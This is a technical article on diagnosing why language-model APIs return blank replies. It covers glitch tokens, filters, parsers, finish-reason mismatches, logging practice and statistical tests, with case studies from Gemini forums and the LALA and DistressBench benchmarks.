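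Glitch tokens still exist. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and run the same three kinds of test on the whole vocabulary of ten open models. At least one test failed for 17.17% of tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B. These rates probably overstate the share of untrained tokens, because language models can miscount letters even in ordinary words.

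The paper also includes "rastructure", a glitch token that may not come from a mismatch between two collections of text. Tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, and "rastructure" is an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure". The tokenizer nearly always completes the merge, so "rastructure" rarely appears by itself in the model's input.

Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, and 85.10% of the replacements passed all three tests. The models could therefore usually handle the text when it was split into ordinary tokens.

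These tests count both empty replies and wrong words as failures, so the failure rates don't measure how often a glitch token produces a blank. Li and colleagues mention that a glitch token can make a model decline to generate further text. But when they sorted the faulty responses into five types, misspellings and random characters were the most common. In Tang and colleagues' main example, the model mistakes "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a fort-building game. A glitch token is therefore an unlikely explanation for a blank, unless the prompt contains an odd username, product name or code identifier.

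### Special tokens and broken characters

A tokenizer can also turn ordinary text the user typed into a special token. Special tokens have written forms that appear in documentation, chat logs and code, so a benchmark question about chat templates might well contain one. The tokenizer should split that string into ordinary tokens. If it produces the special token instead, it may close the user's turn in the middle of the question. The model then receives part of the question and some stray text that belongs to no turn, and may end its own turn immediately.

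The same confusion can occur in the output. Suppose a researcher asks a model to repeat the written form of its stop token. If the model generates the actual stop token instead of the characters, the reply comes back empty with a normal stop reason. Searching the prompts for the written forms of special tokens is a quick way to find such cases.

Characters can be lost or garbled when their bytes are split between tokens. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a plain English letter takes one byte, "é" takes two, most Chinese characters take three and many emoji take four. Some tokens contain only part of a character. If generation stops partway through one, the decoder may insert a replacement symbol, drop the incomplete bytes or raise an error. If it drops them and the answer contained nothing else, the result is blank. This can happen when a one-token limit cuts off an answer that is a single emoji.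 A streaming client that decodes each piece separately can also lose characters, even when the complete answer is valid.

*Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty response.text*, a thread on Google's developer forum, includes a report of a related fault. A request to Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, but the user's Ruby program failed with an error about the byte C3, which begins "é" and many other accented letters. The program had labeled the reply as binary data. Ruby can't convert data with that label to UTF-8 if it contains any non-ASCII characters, even when the bytes are valid. An answer in unaccented English would have got through. In a multilingual benchmark, a bug like this could make a model look worse at French than it is.

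### Answers filed in the wrong place

The parser typically finds the start of a reasoning model's answer by looking for the special token that closes the reasoning. If the model leaves that token out, or the parser misses it, the whole answer can end up in the reasoning field.

*Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts* describes a reply that fits this explanation. The usage record listed 3,688 prompt tokens, 1,737 reasoning tokens and 2,945 answer tokens, but the only part in the reply was labeled as reasoning. The user got the same result with high and low reasoning effort, with and without streaming, and from five Google Cloud projects. It is plausible that the answer was misfiled as reasoning, but nobody confirmed it. The request also allowed web searches, so some of the 2,945 tokens may have been search calls.

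Client software can then make the problem harder to see, because one program may report a blank reply as an error while another accepts it as an empty answer. roomote (2026), a bot that proposes code changes, examined a coding tool in which Gemini 3 Pro caused an error about every two or three requests. The tool checked each reply only for text and tool calls, so it treated a reply containing only reasoning as a failure. Oppong08 (2026) submitted a fix for Google's kit for building agents, which accepted a reply with no parts, zero output tokens and the finish reason `STOP` as a successful final answer.

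A gateway that presents Gemini's replies in OpenAI's format has to translate Google's finish reasons, and its code may default to `stop` for any value it has no mapping for. A reply that a safety filter emptied then looks like one that ended normally. At least one open-source gateway did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro until a developer corrected it. Researchers who use a gateway need the provider's original reply as well as the translated one.

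### The LALA benchmark

For *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) put 236 questions about language and literature to 17 models, and 41 of the 4,012 replies were blank. In a second run, they used up to ten rewordings of each of 222 questions, and 860 of 36,227 replies failed. One model produced 757 of those failures.

| Model | Blanks in the first run (236 questions) | Failures in the second run (2,131 prompts) | What the records show |
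|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B Base | 22 | 0 | Blank answers, no cause given |
| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 0 | 757 | Token identifiers but no readable answer |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7 | 27 | No message text in the first run |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 47 | No cause given in the first run, content filtering in the second |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 6 | 29 | In the first run, two empty replies and four without the expected answer field |
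| The other 12 models | 0 | 0 | |

Ministral Reasoning answered every question in the first run but failed on 35.5% of the prompts in the second. Between the runs, Foster and colleagues reworded the questions and lowered this model's temperature from 1 to 0. The failed records contained token identifiers, the numbers that a decoder turns into text, which suggests a decoding fault.

The pattern of failures suggests a cause other than a broken decoder, though, since a broken decoder should affect all questions about equally. At a failure rate of 35.5%, a question with ten versions would fail on all of them about once in 31,000 cases, but Ministral failed on every version of 23 of the 222 questions. In the first run, GPT-OSS and Gemma left 12 different questions blank between them, and seven of those are among Ministral's 23, compared with about one expected by chance.

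Something about the questions therefore seems to have mattered. They may have led to very long reasoning, and at temperature 0 Ministral may have become stuck in a loop, as MiniMax M2.5 did. The record would then contain many tokens but no answer. Foster and colleagues don't identify the cause, but decoding the stored identifiers with the model's tokenizer should show whether they contain unfinished reasoning or a good answer.

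Foster and colleagues scored every failure as zero, which greatly lowered Ministral Reasoning's score. GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded the second run, gave Ministral Reasoning 19.3% and Ministral Instruct 27.9%. On the 199 questions that remained after the failures were left out, Reasoning scored 29.8% and Instruct 28.3%.

Fable's 47 failures in the second run had a different cause. The logs record content filtering for all of them, including every version of three questions. One of the three asks for a linguistic analysis of the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous". Another contains a passage from Kant with the word "genome" inserted, which may have triggered a biology filter. Fable had also left these three questions blank in the first run, probably because of filtering too. Filtering is a weaker explanation for Fable's other three blanks in that run, because Fable answered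 at least one rewording of each question.

### Gemini's blanks with a normal stop

The largest collection of unexplained blank answers concerns Google's Gemini models. In April 2025, Hughes started the thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty response.text*, reporting that requests with web search sometimes returned no text and the finish reason `STOP`. The thread had 238 replies by April 2026, according to a list of related topics in *this issue is happening for months*. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed tool call request ID*, the code editor company Cursor says that clean stops without a visible error are specific to Gemini and that it pressed Google for weeks to fix them.

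Users report very different rates of blank answers. In the Gemini 2.5 thread, one user puts the rate at a third of requests with web search. In *finishReason STOP but parts is missing inside candidate*, another reports 70–80% of requests over almost two weeks. People with a problem are more likely to post, so we can't infer much about the average user from these figures.

The token counts are more informative. The table shows five blank replies, all with the finish reason `STOP`. The one-line test comes from a later page of the Gemini 2.5 thread, and the JSON request comes from Vemuri (2025), *Intermittent failure with FinishReason STOP*.

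| Request | Prompt tokens | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line test, 2.5 Pro (Gemini 2.5 thread) | 51 | None listed | None listed | 51 |
| Documents, 2.5 Pro (*finishReason STOP but parts is missing inside candidate*) | 12,875 | 13 | None listed | 12,888 |
| JSON request, 2.5 Pro (Vemuri) | 2,104 | 111 | None listed | 2,215 |
| Unspecified, 2.5 Flash preview (Gemini 2.5 thread) | 518 | None listed | None listed | 6,628 |
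| Web search allowed, 3 Pro (*Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*) | 3,688 | 1,737 | 2,945 | 8,370 |

A single fault is unlikely to explain all of these cases. The record for the one-line test lists no generated tokens, so the model may never have run. In the two cases with a little reasoning, the model may have produced its stop token early, or the server may have interrupted the response. The Flash preview reply has 6,110 tokens that its record doesn't assign to anything, which suggests the model generated a lot of output and the user received none of it.

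The most careful test is in a second thread, Hughes's *Gemini 3.0 Pro preview with empty response.text*. In December 2025, another user asked three Gemini models to describe 100 videos in JSON, five times each. Gemini 3 Pro returned five blank replies in 500 requests, and the other two models returned none. The blank replies used between 2,834 and 6,401 reasoning tokens under a cap of 65,536, so the cap wasn't the cause. In one, the reasoning ended with a statement that the final JSON was ready, but no JSON followed.

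All five of the user's blank answers occurred in the fifth run, and the same videos had produced answers in the other four. If blanks fell on the runs at random, all five would land in the same run only about once in 625 tries. A temporary fault in Google's service explains this better than a general tendency of the model to stop early. The user concluded that the fault lay in the model, which "believes" it has already written the answer. That would fit a stop token straight after the reasoning.

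Google's representatives mostly acknowledged the problem without explaining it. They asked Hughes for the prompts, which were too sensitive to share, and then passed the issue to engineers. In Wu Li's thread *Empty response.text from Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a representative wrote that engineers knew about the empty responses and were working on a fix. Vemuri received the same message. Google couldn't reproduce the fault in the Gemini 3 video test at first, but later escalated it.

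In *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, a representative suggested that a user transcribing a herbarium sheet turn off the adjustable safety filters. But the user with the 70–80% failure rate had already turned them off, and the safety ratings in the reply were all negligible. A user in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview* had also turned them off and still got blanks on code changes from well-known open-source projects. A filter for copied material could conceivably react to such code, but Google has a separate finish reason for that. Someone in that thread attributed the blanks to "Internal Output Suppression" and "Confidence Dropout", but Google hasn't confirmed that either exists.

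Users have proposed several other causes, and the evidence for them conflicts:

- **Overload.** Many blanks came at certain hours and alongside server errors, and one user in Wu Li's thread saw failures begin at 7 a.m. each day. Others doubted that busy periods were the cause.
- **The account.** A user in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview* ran the same code with two keys. The old key returned hundreds of blanks, while a new account's key returned none in 1,000 video frames and was five times faster. In the Gemini 2.5 thread, a team cut its blanks sharply by retrying with a key from another project. If the prompts and code are the same, the difference must lie in how Google handles the requests.
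- **Repeated prompts.** Some users in the Gemini 2.5 thread stopped the blanks by adding a unique number to each prompt, but others tried this without success.
- **Caching.** In the Gemini 2.5 thread, a user suspected that Google's cache of repeated prompts left the model with no reasoning tokens. Setting a reasoning budget of 2,048 tokens cured the blanks. The user with the 70–80% failure rate tried several budgets and still got blanks, and many blank replies do contain reasoning tokens.
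- **The client library.** Hughes found that the same code failed in one environment and worked in another. But users who called the API directly, without Google's library, also got blanks.

Tool calls seem to make blank answers more common. One user in the Gemini 2.5 thread largely prevented them by adding a line of text after the tool result, telling the model to respond or take the next step. Anthropic advises against this for Claude, because text after a tool result can cause blank answers. A harness that adds the line for both models could therefore prevent blank answers from Gemini but cause them from Claude.

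In *Gemini 3.5 Flash with streamGenerateContent + automatic function calling stops* (2026), a user asked for a town's birth rate through Google's Python library, which can run a tool for the model and send the result back automatically. The library ran the tool, which found the right statistic, but the stream then ended with an empty string and `STOP`. The user's log shows only one request to Google. If the log is complete, the library never sent the tool's result back, so the model could not write the final answer. Google said it had reproduced this version of the fault in the library and was working on a fix, and advised users to turn off streaming in the meantime.

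## Which tests tell the causes apart from outside?

Many of the Gemini users had only a finish reason and a few token counts, which weren't enough to tell an early stop from a fault at Google. Blank replies can also be hard to reproduce, so it's worth saving the evidence from every call as it happens, since no one knows in advance which calls will fail.

### What to log

For every call, including those that return an answer, a harness should save:

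- the full request, with the output cap, temperature, reasoning effort and stop sequences
- the raw response, before a library converts it, or every event of a streamed reply with its arrival time
- the stop reason in the provider's own spelling, with any field that explains it
- every token count, including reasoning, cached and total tokens
- when the call started, when the first piece of the reply arrived and when the reply ended
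- the model requested, and the model and version named in the reply
- the route, meaning the host, any gateway, the account and the version of the client library
- the provider's identifier for the request

The successful calls serve as a baseline. A blank that took three seconds is informative only if the same model normally takes much longer.

A library can hide differences in the raw response. In OpenAI's Python library, a missing field and a null field both become `None`, according to *Logging and debugging*. The library separately records which fields the reply contained, but a results file that stores only `None` loses that information.

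A log of the request can show mistakes that aren't visible in the text of the messages. For long or tool-heavy tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends labeling each earlier assistant message as commentary or as a final answer, partly to prevent early stopping. If a harness drops those labels when it resends a conversation, the log will show that they are missing, even though the messages still read correctly.

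The settings in force may also differ from the ones the researcher chose. OpenAI's Responses API repeats the cap in its reply, so it is easy to check. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, found that Gemini 3 models ignore the older `thinkingBudget` option and use their default level of reasoning without returning an error. Potash's software removes any option that an API rejects, tries again, and notes the removal in the results file. Without that note, a researcher might believe that a run used temperature 0 when the API had rejected that setting.

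The model's name matters because a model's behavior can change between snapshots, its dated versions. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns of this and recommends requesting a fixed snapshot. Google returns the version in the `modelVersion` field. If a researcher has turned on Anthropic's option to pass blocked requests to another model, a later turn may go straight to that model with no marker in the content. Anthropic lists the models that ran in `usage.iterations`, so a harness should save that field too.

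Request identifiers are mainly useful when asking the provider for help. OpenAI returns one in the `x-request-id` header and accepts one that the user creates. If the connection breaks before a reply arrives, OpenAI can use the user's identifier to check whether it received the request. The `openai-processing-ms` header gives the time OpenAI spent on the request, which helps distinguish a slow model from a slow network.

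### Signs of each cause

The table shows what to expect if the provider fills in every field correctly. "Normal" means `stop`, `end_turn` or `STOP`.

| Cause | Stop reason | Output and reasoning tokens | Latency | Repeats at temperature 1 | Higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ended its turn at once | Normal | Two or three, plus any reasoning | Very short without reasoning | Blank in some or all runs | No effect |
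| A stop sequence matched at once | Normal, or `stop_sequence` at Anthropic | A few, plus any reasoning | Very short without reasoning | Blank whenever the answer opens that way | No effect |
| Reasoning used up the cap | `length` or its equivalent | At the cap, all reasoning | Long | Blank in some or all runs | Answer appears, unless the model is in a loop |
| An input filter blocked the prompt | A filter's reason, or an error | Zero or one | Very short | Blank almost every time | No effect |
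| An output filter removed the answer | A filter's reason | From zero to a full answer | Up to that of a full answer | Depends on the answer | No effect |
| The refusal is in another field | Normal | Enough for a sentence | Fairly short | Blank in most runs | No effect |
| A parser or decoder lost the answer | Normal, or a parsing failure | Enough for a full answer | As for a full answer | Depends on the answer's format | No effect |
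| The provider's server failed | Normal or missing | Often none listed | Anything | Blanks cluster in time | No effect |

Latency is a useful check on the token counts because the researcher can measure it independently. *Gpt-5.6*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives speeds of 60 to 92 tokens per second for the GPT-5.6 models. At those speeds, 16,384 reasoning tokens take roughly three to four and a half minutes. If a blank answer arrives after four seconds, the model can't have reached a cap of that size, even if the usage record lists that many tokens.

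You can't use a short wait to tell an input filter from an early stop, though. Both involve almost no generation, and network and queueing delays can easily exceed the difference in processing time.

The total can also be used to check the other counts. Google Cloud defines its total as the sum of the tokens in the prompt, the answer, the reasoning and any tool results. If the listed parts add up to less than the total, some tokens are missing from the record. These could be tool results, which are input to the model, rather than a lost answer. Tool results are therefore another possible explanation for the 6,110 unexplained tokens in the Gemini 2.5 Flash preview reply.

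### Where the fields mislead

Potash lost a whole arm of an experiment because the software didn't recognize one model's spelling of a stop reason. Six models each played 68 games, asking yes-or-no questions to identify one of up to 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs. Potash wanted the software to reject any reply that had reached the output cap, since a fragment can look like a valid move. The software checked for `max_tokens`, Anthropic's spelling, but Gemini 3.8 Flash returned `MAX_TOKENS`.

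The check therefore never worked for Gemini, and the software picked moves out of unfinished reasoning. This affected 96 calls in 33 of Gemini's 68 games, including all eight games with 1,024 paragraphs, all of which Gemini lost. When Potash reran those eight, Gemini won six. The rerun also lowered the reasoning effort from high to medium, so the correct spelling alone might not have produced six wins. But the original score of zero clearly didn't measure how well Gemini plays.

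Potash's corrected check ignores capitalization, recognizes every known spelling and warns about any unfamiliar value. The warning is probably the most useful part, because providers keep adding stop reasons. Anthropic, for example, now has `model_context_window_exceeded` for replies that fill the context window before they reach the cap. A harness that checks only for `max_tokens` would treat such a reply as complete.

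Software that translates stop reasons into a common vocabulary reduces this problem but can lose information. NVIDIA's *Enum Finish Reason* lists five values: complete, length, tool use, content filter and unknown. The content-filter value covers OpenAI's stop reasons, but the list doesn't mention Anthropic's `refusal`, so a block by Anthropic's classifiers would presumably become "unknown". LiteLLM, a library for calling many providers, converts their stop reasons to OpenAI's vocabulary. The gateway described in OpenRouter's *Standardized finish reasons* (2025) returns the converted value and also includes the original in a field called `native_finish_reason`.

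Token counts have similar problems. Potash found that xAI reports reasoning tokens separately from `completion_tokens`, whereas OpenAI includes them in that count. One xAI reply listed 3,853 reasoning tokens and 308 completion tokens, which would be impossible under OpenAI's convention. Interpreting xAI's counts by OpenAI's convention made the cost look about 90% lower than it was. With a blank answer, the same mistake could leave out thousands of reasoning tokens and make a reply that reached its token limit look like one that stopped early.

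Even one provider's records can be inconsistent. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens* describes a GPT-5 answer that broke off mid-sentence under a cap of 200 tokens but had the status `completed`. The usage record listed 180 output tokens, including 64 for reasoning, so comparing the count with the cap would not have revealed the truncation either.

Another user in the thread found that GPT-5's reasoning counts rose in steps of 64. A cap of 63 produced a count of 0, and a cap of 64 produced a count of 64. If OpenAI rounds down to a multiple of 64, the model may have used 84 reasoning tokens in the "cell" reply, which would account for the missing 20. Rounding down would also mean that a blank caused by a cap below 64 can show a reasoning count of 0, as a blocked prompt does.

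The *Gpt-5.6* thread reports the opposite error. A user who runs chess games between language models asked GPT-5.6 Terra for a single move. The reply was four characters long, but the usage record listed 466,818 output tokens, of which only 21,064 were reasoning. OpenAI billed the user for the larger number. A second user got a blank answer from GPT-5.6 Luna under a cap of 16,384 tokens. The record listed the correct stop reason and exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens, but it also listed 273,250 output tokens.

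The users worked out a likely cause. These models return their reasoning in blocks of about 512 tokens, and OpenAI's software seems to add the running total again after every block. With R reasoning tokens in k equal blocks, that would add up to:

R/k + 2R/k + … + R = R × (k + 1)/2

For the blank reply, R was 16,384 and k was 32, so the formula gives 270,336, about 1% below the reported count. For replies that finish, the correct total must also be added to the formula's result. Latency supports this explanation. If the reported output count were correct, the worst-affected chess call would have generated about 2,000 tokens per second for 226 seconds, far above the 60 to 92 tokens per second that the reasoning counts imply.

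The error was also intermittent. According to the first user, the counts for an older model, o3, changed from correct to inflated within four minutes on May 29, 2026, with no change to the user's code. OpenAI's staff escalated the reports, and the thread ends without a confirmed fix. A researcher comparing blanks from different days should therefore check that successful calls still have plausible counts.

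Small output token counts can depend on which service handles the request. Anthropic's example of a blocked request to Claude Fable 5 has 0 output tokens, but AWS, Amazon's cloud service, shows 1 in its own example, so a rule that requires exactly zero would miss the AWS case. A free reply also doesn't prove that the model never ran. OpenRouter's *Zero Completion Insurance* waives the charge when a reply has no output tokens and either a blank finish reason or an error, even if the provider charged for the prompt.

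### Raising the cap and repeating the call

Raising the token cap tests one of the most common causes and takes one extra setting. OpenAI's suggested reserve of 25,000 tokens is a reasonable value to try. If the reply is still blank and used only three tokens both times, the cap wasn't the cause. If answers appear reliably at the higher cap and blanks persist at the old one, the cap almost certainly caused the blanks.

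If the reply fills the higher cap too, the model may be in a loop or may need more tokens than the cap allows. In Potash's game, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning about a single move and reached its maximum of 64,000 output tokens before finishing the visible answer. Potash found that raising the cap didn't help, because the reasoning grew to fill it, but that lowering the effort to medium did.

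It's best to change one setting at a time. *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* describes occasional blanks from an open model on a commercial host, which stopped after the user raised the cap and set the reasoning effort to low. Both changes leave more room for the answer, so the result fits the user's theory that reasoning had used up the cap. But it doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

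A cap test can also cause blank answers itself. GPT-5.4 returned a blank when a user turned reasoning off and set a cap of 100, but it answered normally without a cap. The test should raise or remove the cap, not compare several very low values.

Repeating the call unchanged at temperature 1 separates causes that depend on sampling from those that don't. If some runs return answers, the cause could be an early stop, a stop sequence, variable reasoning or an output filter, but not an input filter that always treats the prompt the same way. If every run is blank, an input filter becomes more likely, but a model that stops immediately 99% of the time would produce the same result.

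Three of Potash's six models rejected or ignored the temperature setting. Their outputs varied anyway, and one game went from a win to a loss when Potash repeated it with the same configuration. With such models, repeating the same request serves as the test.

Filters aren't always consistent either. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, blocked one of Potash's prompts ten times in a row after the same prompt had passed twice. The block arrived as an HTTP 400 error, but a filter that returns blanks could be just as inconsistent. Potash therefore treated any block as real but accepted a pass only after three in a row. If a filter wrongly let a prompt through one time in ten, and each try were independent, it would do so three times in a row only once in 1,000 sets of three tries.

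### Streaming the reply and changing the wording

Streaming a reply shows what arrived before it ended. If part of an answer arrives, followed by a filter's stop reason, an output filter cut the answer off. If the stream contains text but the harness stores an empty string, the fault is in the client. If only reasoning arrives, the model may have reached the token cap before answering, or the parser may have labeled the answer as reasoning. If the stream ends with no reasoning or text, the model may have stopped early or the prompt may have been blocked.

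The harness has to keep every event, because Google sends its reason for blocking a prompt only in the first chunk, while Anthropic sends its stop reason near the end. The final event can also be wrong or missing. *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API* reports that when streams hit the token limit, they sometimes ended with an event that marked the response as completed, and sometimes the connection dropped.

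Streaming may reveal text that a non-streamed reply leaves out. If Anthropic's classifiers block an answer partway through and a second model takes over, the stream keeps the first model's partial text, but a non-streamed reply omits it. Streaming may also change the result, because the provider can use different software or filter settings for it. If the blank disappears when the reply is streamed, the researcher should repeat the non-streamed request to check whether it still comes back blank.

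Rewording the prompt takes more work, since someone has to check that the meaning stays the same. It helps to vary the beginning, the end and any unusual words separately. If the model answers after a closing code fence is removed, it was probably treating the prompt as a finished document. If it answers after an odd username is replaced, the cause may be a glitch token. If ten very different versions all get blank answers, the cause is more likely to be the topic or something outside the prompt.

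If a reworded prompt gets an answer, that doesn't rule out a filter as the cause of the blank, because filters also react to wording. It also doesn't show that the model refused the original prompt. At temperature 0, rewording can bring back the answer just by slightly lowering the stop token's probability.

For a long prompt, the quickest approach is bisection, which means removing half of the text and checking whether the problem remains. Potash used it to find which of 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs had caused Moonshot's blocks. In 105 calls, the search isolated three paragraphs, about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual who was the victim of a political purge, and a Hong Kong activist whom Chinese authorities had detained. The paragraph about the activist also caused blocks at Z.ai, another Chinese provider.

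Bisection finds the text that triggers a problem but may not show why it does. The paragraph about the activist mentioned a charge of soliciting prostitutes, which the activist denies, so Z.ai's filter might have reacted to sexual content. The paragraph passed when Potash deleted the sentence with that phrase, but the same sentence also described the detention. Potash would have had to remove each part separately to tell the two explanations apart.

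### Trying other models and other routes

The next test is to send the same request through the same gateway and harness to another model from the same company. If that model answers reliably, the shared software is probably working. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of replies to people in distress, ran this test with two other Claude models.

If the sibling model answers, the blank could still have come from either the first model or its filters, because a company may filter its models differently. If the sibling also returns blanks, the likely causes are the prompt, the harness, the gateway or a filter that the company uses for both models. The researcher should check the `model` field before drawing either conclusion, because a fallback option could have sent both requests to the same model.

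Another test keeps the same model but changes the service used to reach it. A researcher who normally uses a gateway can call the provider directly, and some models are also available through a second cloud company. If the direct route returns answers and the gateway returns blanks, the cause is probably the gateway or its settings. If both return blanks at the same rate, the cause is probably the prompt, the model or a filter that both routes share.

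Two services may run the same model slightly differently, which makes them hard to compare. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers can serve one model with many legitimate differences, some of which resemble a change of temperature. Its method allows for these differences when comparing the replies with probabilities from a local copy of the model. It met its standard for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest services tested, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect 10% substitution of another model. The API charges were only a few cents, but the researcher must be able to run the model locally.

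A few odd replies are therefore weak evidence that a gateway has swapped the model. A more useful test for blanks is to compare how often they occur on each route, with the same prompts and settings and enough repeats.

### Looking at token probabilities

If the API returned the probability of the stop token at the first step, you could measure the chance of an early stop directly with one request. A log probability of −1.2 would mean a chance of about 30%, because e^−1.2 is about 0.30. Google's format has room for this information, since it can list the most likely tokens at each step with their identifiers and log probabilities.

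OpenAI's models are less helpful. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that the company's reasoning models don't return probabilities, and that where OpenAI does offer them, it hides special tokens. Later models seem to allow them when reasoning is off. But *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that asking for a reply in a fixed JSON format returned an empty list of probabilities, so an empty list is not evidence about the reply. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* describes a request that worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini without a useful error message.

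When an API hides the stop token but returns the other probabilities unchanged, a researcher can use them to calculate an upper limit on the stop token's probability. If the probabilities of the 20 most likely visible tokens at the first step add up to 0.97, the stop token can have at most 0.03. This works only if the provider hasn't rescaled the visible probabilities to make up for the hidden ones, which is hard to check from outside. Counting blank answers over many repeated requests is slower but doesn't depend on that assumption.

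Token probabilities can also show whether a model has changed since the blank occurred. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that the values usually vary between identical requests, but their averages are stable enough for a simple statistical test. The test requested one token at a time and could detect a change as small as a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Running a test like this alongside a benchmark would show whether a blank disappeared because the model changed.

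### What repeated runs can show

Suppose a prompt has a probability p of coming back blank, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no blanks in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with that result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 100 runs produce no blanks, the blank rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The same calculation puts the rate above about 97% if all 100 runs are blank.

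| Runs | Upper limit if no run is blank | The 3/n rule | Lower limit if every run is blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 74% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 97.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 99.0% |

When only some runs return blanks, a small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of the blank rate. Three blanks in ten runs are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, while 30 in 100 narrow the range to between 21% and 40%. Comparing two settings takes even more runs. Suppose one gives five blanks in ten and the other gives two. If both had the same blank rate, a difference at least that large would still occur about 35% of the time.

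This matters most when someone tests a remedy. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 2% chance of a blank, and 20 of them come back blank. If the researcher reruns those 20 with a new setting that does nothing, only 0.4 of them on average will come back blank again, and the setting will seem to have fixed the problem. A fair test reruns the same prompts under both the old and new settings, preferably alternating between them.

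What the 3/n rule estimates also depends on whether the researcher repeated one prompt or sent many different ones. If 300 different prompts, each sent once, return no blanks, the average blank rate for prompts of that kind is at most about 1%. One prompt in the next batch could still come back blank every time, and the researcher would have to send it repeatedly to measure its rate.

The weakest assumption is that each repeat is independent of the others. In the Gemini 3 video test, all five blanks came in the last of five runs, so 100 repeats within one bad hour would have given a very misleading rate. Running 20 repeats on each of five days costs the same and shows much better how the service normally behaves.

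### Combining the evidence

Several weak signs can add up to a fairly confident diagnosis, and Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. The researcher starts with a probability for each cause, multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be under that cause, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) / sum of the same product over all causes

Suppose a gateway has replaced the stop reason of a blank reply, and a researcher is considering three causes. From earlier experience, the researcher estimates a 50% chance of an exhausted cap, 30% of an input filter and 20% of an early stop. The reply used three output tokens. The researcher then repeats the call ten times at temperature 1. The last two rows show an alternative result, with only three of the ten repeats blank. All the numbers are illustrative.

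| | Exhausted cap | Input filter | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a count of three or fewer | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability after the token count | 2% | 59% | 39% |
| Chance of ten blanks in ten repeats | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Probability after ten blanks | 1% | 88% | 11% |
| Chance of three blanks in ten repeats | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Probability after three blanks | 4% | 19% | 77% |

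For the first update, the three products are 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.010, 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.270 and 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.180. Dividing each by their sum, 0.460, gives 2% for the cap, 59% for the filter and 39% for an early stop. The token count nearly rules out the cap, but the filter is still 1.5 times as likely as an early stop because a low count is equally likely under either cause.

Repeating the request separates an input filter from an early stop. The 0.17 for an early stop assumes that, before the first blank, every blank rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. One blank makes high rates more likely, and the chance of ten more is then 1/6. An input filter would normally block every repeat, so ten blanks in ten favor a filter by about five to one. Three blanks in ten favor an early stop by six to one, though a filter as inconsistent as Moonshot's would weaken that conclusion.

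The chance of a low count under an exhausted cap is 0.02 rather than zero because usage records can be wrong. Entering zero would have permanently ruled out the cap as the cause, even if an answer appeared as soon as the researcher raised the cap.

A reply with three tokens will also arrive quickly, so if the researcher multiplied by a separate factor for low latency, they would count the same evidence twice and the result would be too confident. Latency adds evidence only to the extent that the token count might be wrong.

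The calculation also assumes that the blank has one of the three causes. If a temporary server fault had produced the blank and the ten repeats, the table would still show 88% for the filter, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Adding a fourth column for other causes helps, even with a starting probability of only 5%. Repeating the call the next day helps more, since a server fault will probably be gone by then, while an input filter will probably still block the prompt.

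## What does a full diagnosis look like?

In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published *DistressBench*, a test of how language models reply to people in crisis. One model, Claude Fable 5, returned no text in the final turn of 162 of its 2,154 attempts, or 7.5%. The researchers could see only the API's replies and their own logs, and used most of the tests described above to find the cause.

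### The benchmark and its scores

The benchmark has 718 conversations in which a simulated user is suicidal, self-harming or otherwise in distress. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages in advance. The user sends one message in 299 conversations and almost always three in the other 419. The model writes every reply, but three judge models score only the last one. Each conversation has its own list of weighted criteria, such as naming a crisis line, and the score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns. A blank reply earns zero because a person in crisis would feel abandoned by silence.

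The evaluation covered 25 models, each run three times. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 0.884, and the median model scored 0.714. Replies by clinicians scored 0.987, though the clinicians could see the criteria. Models recognized a crisis more reliably than they acted on it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one for directing the user to help. Most of these failures were partial, since the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of a sample of those conversations.

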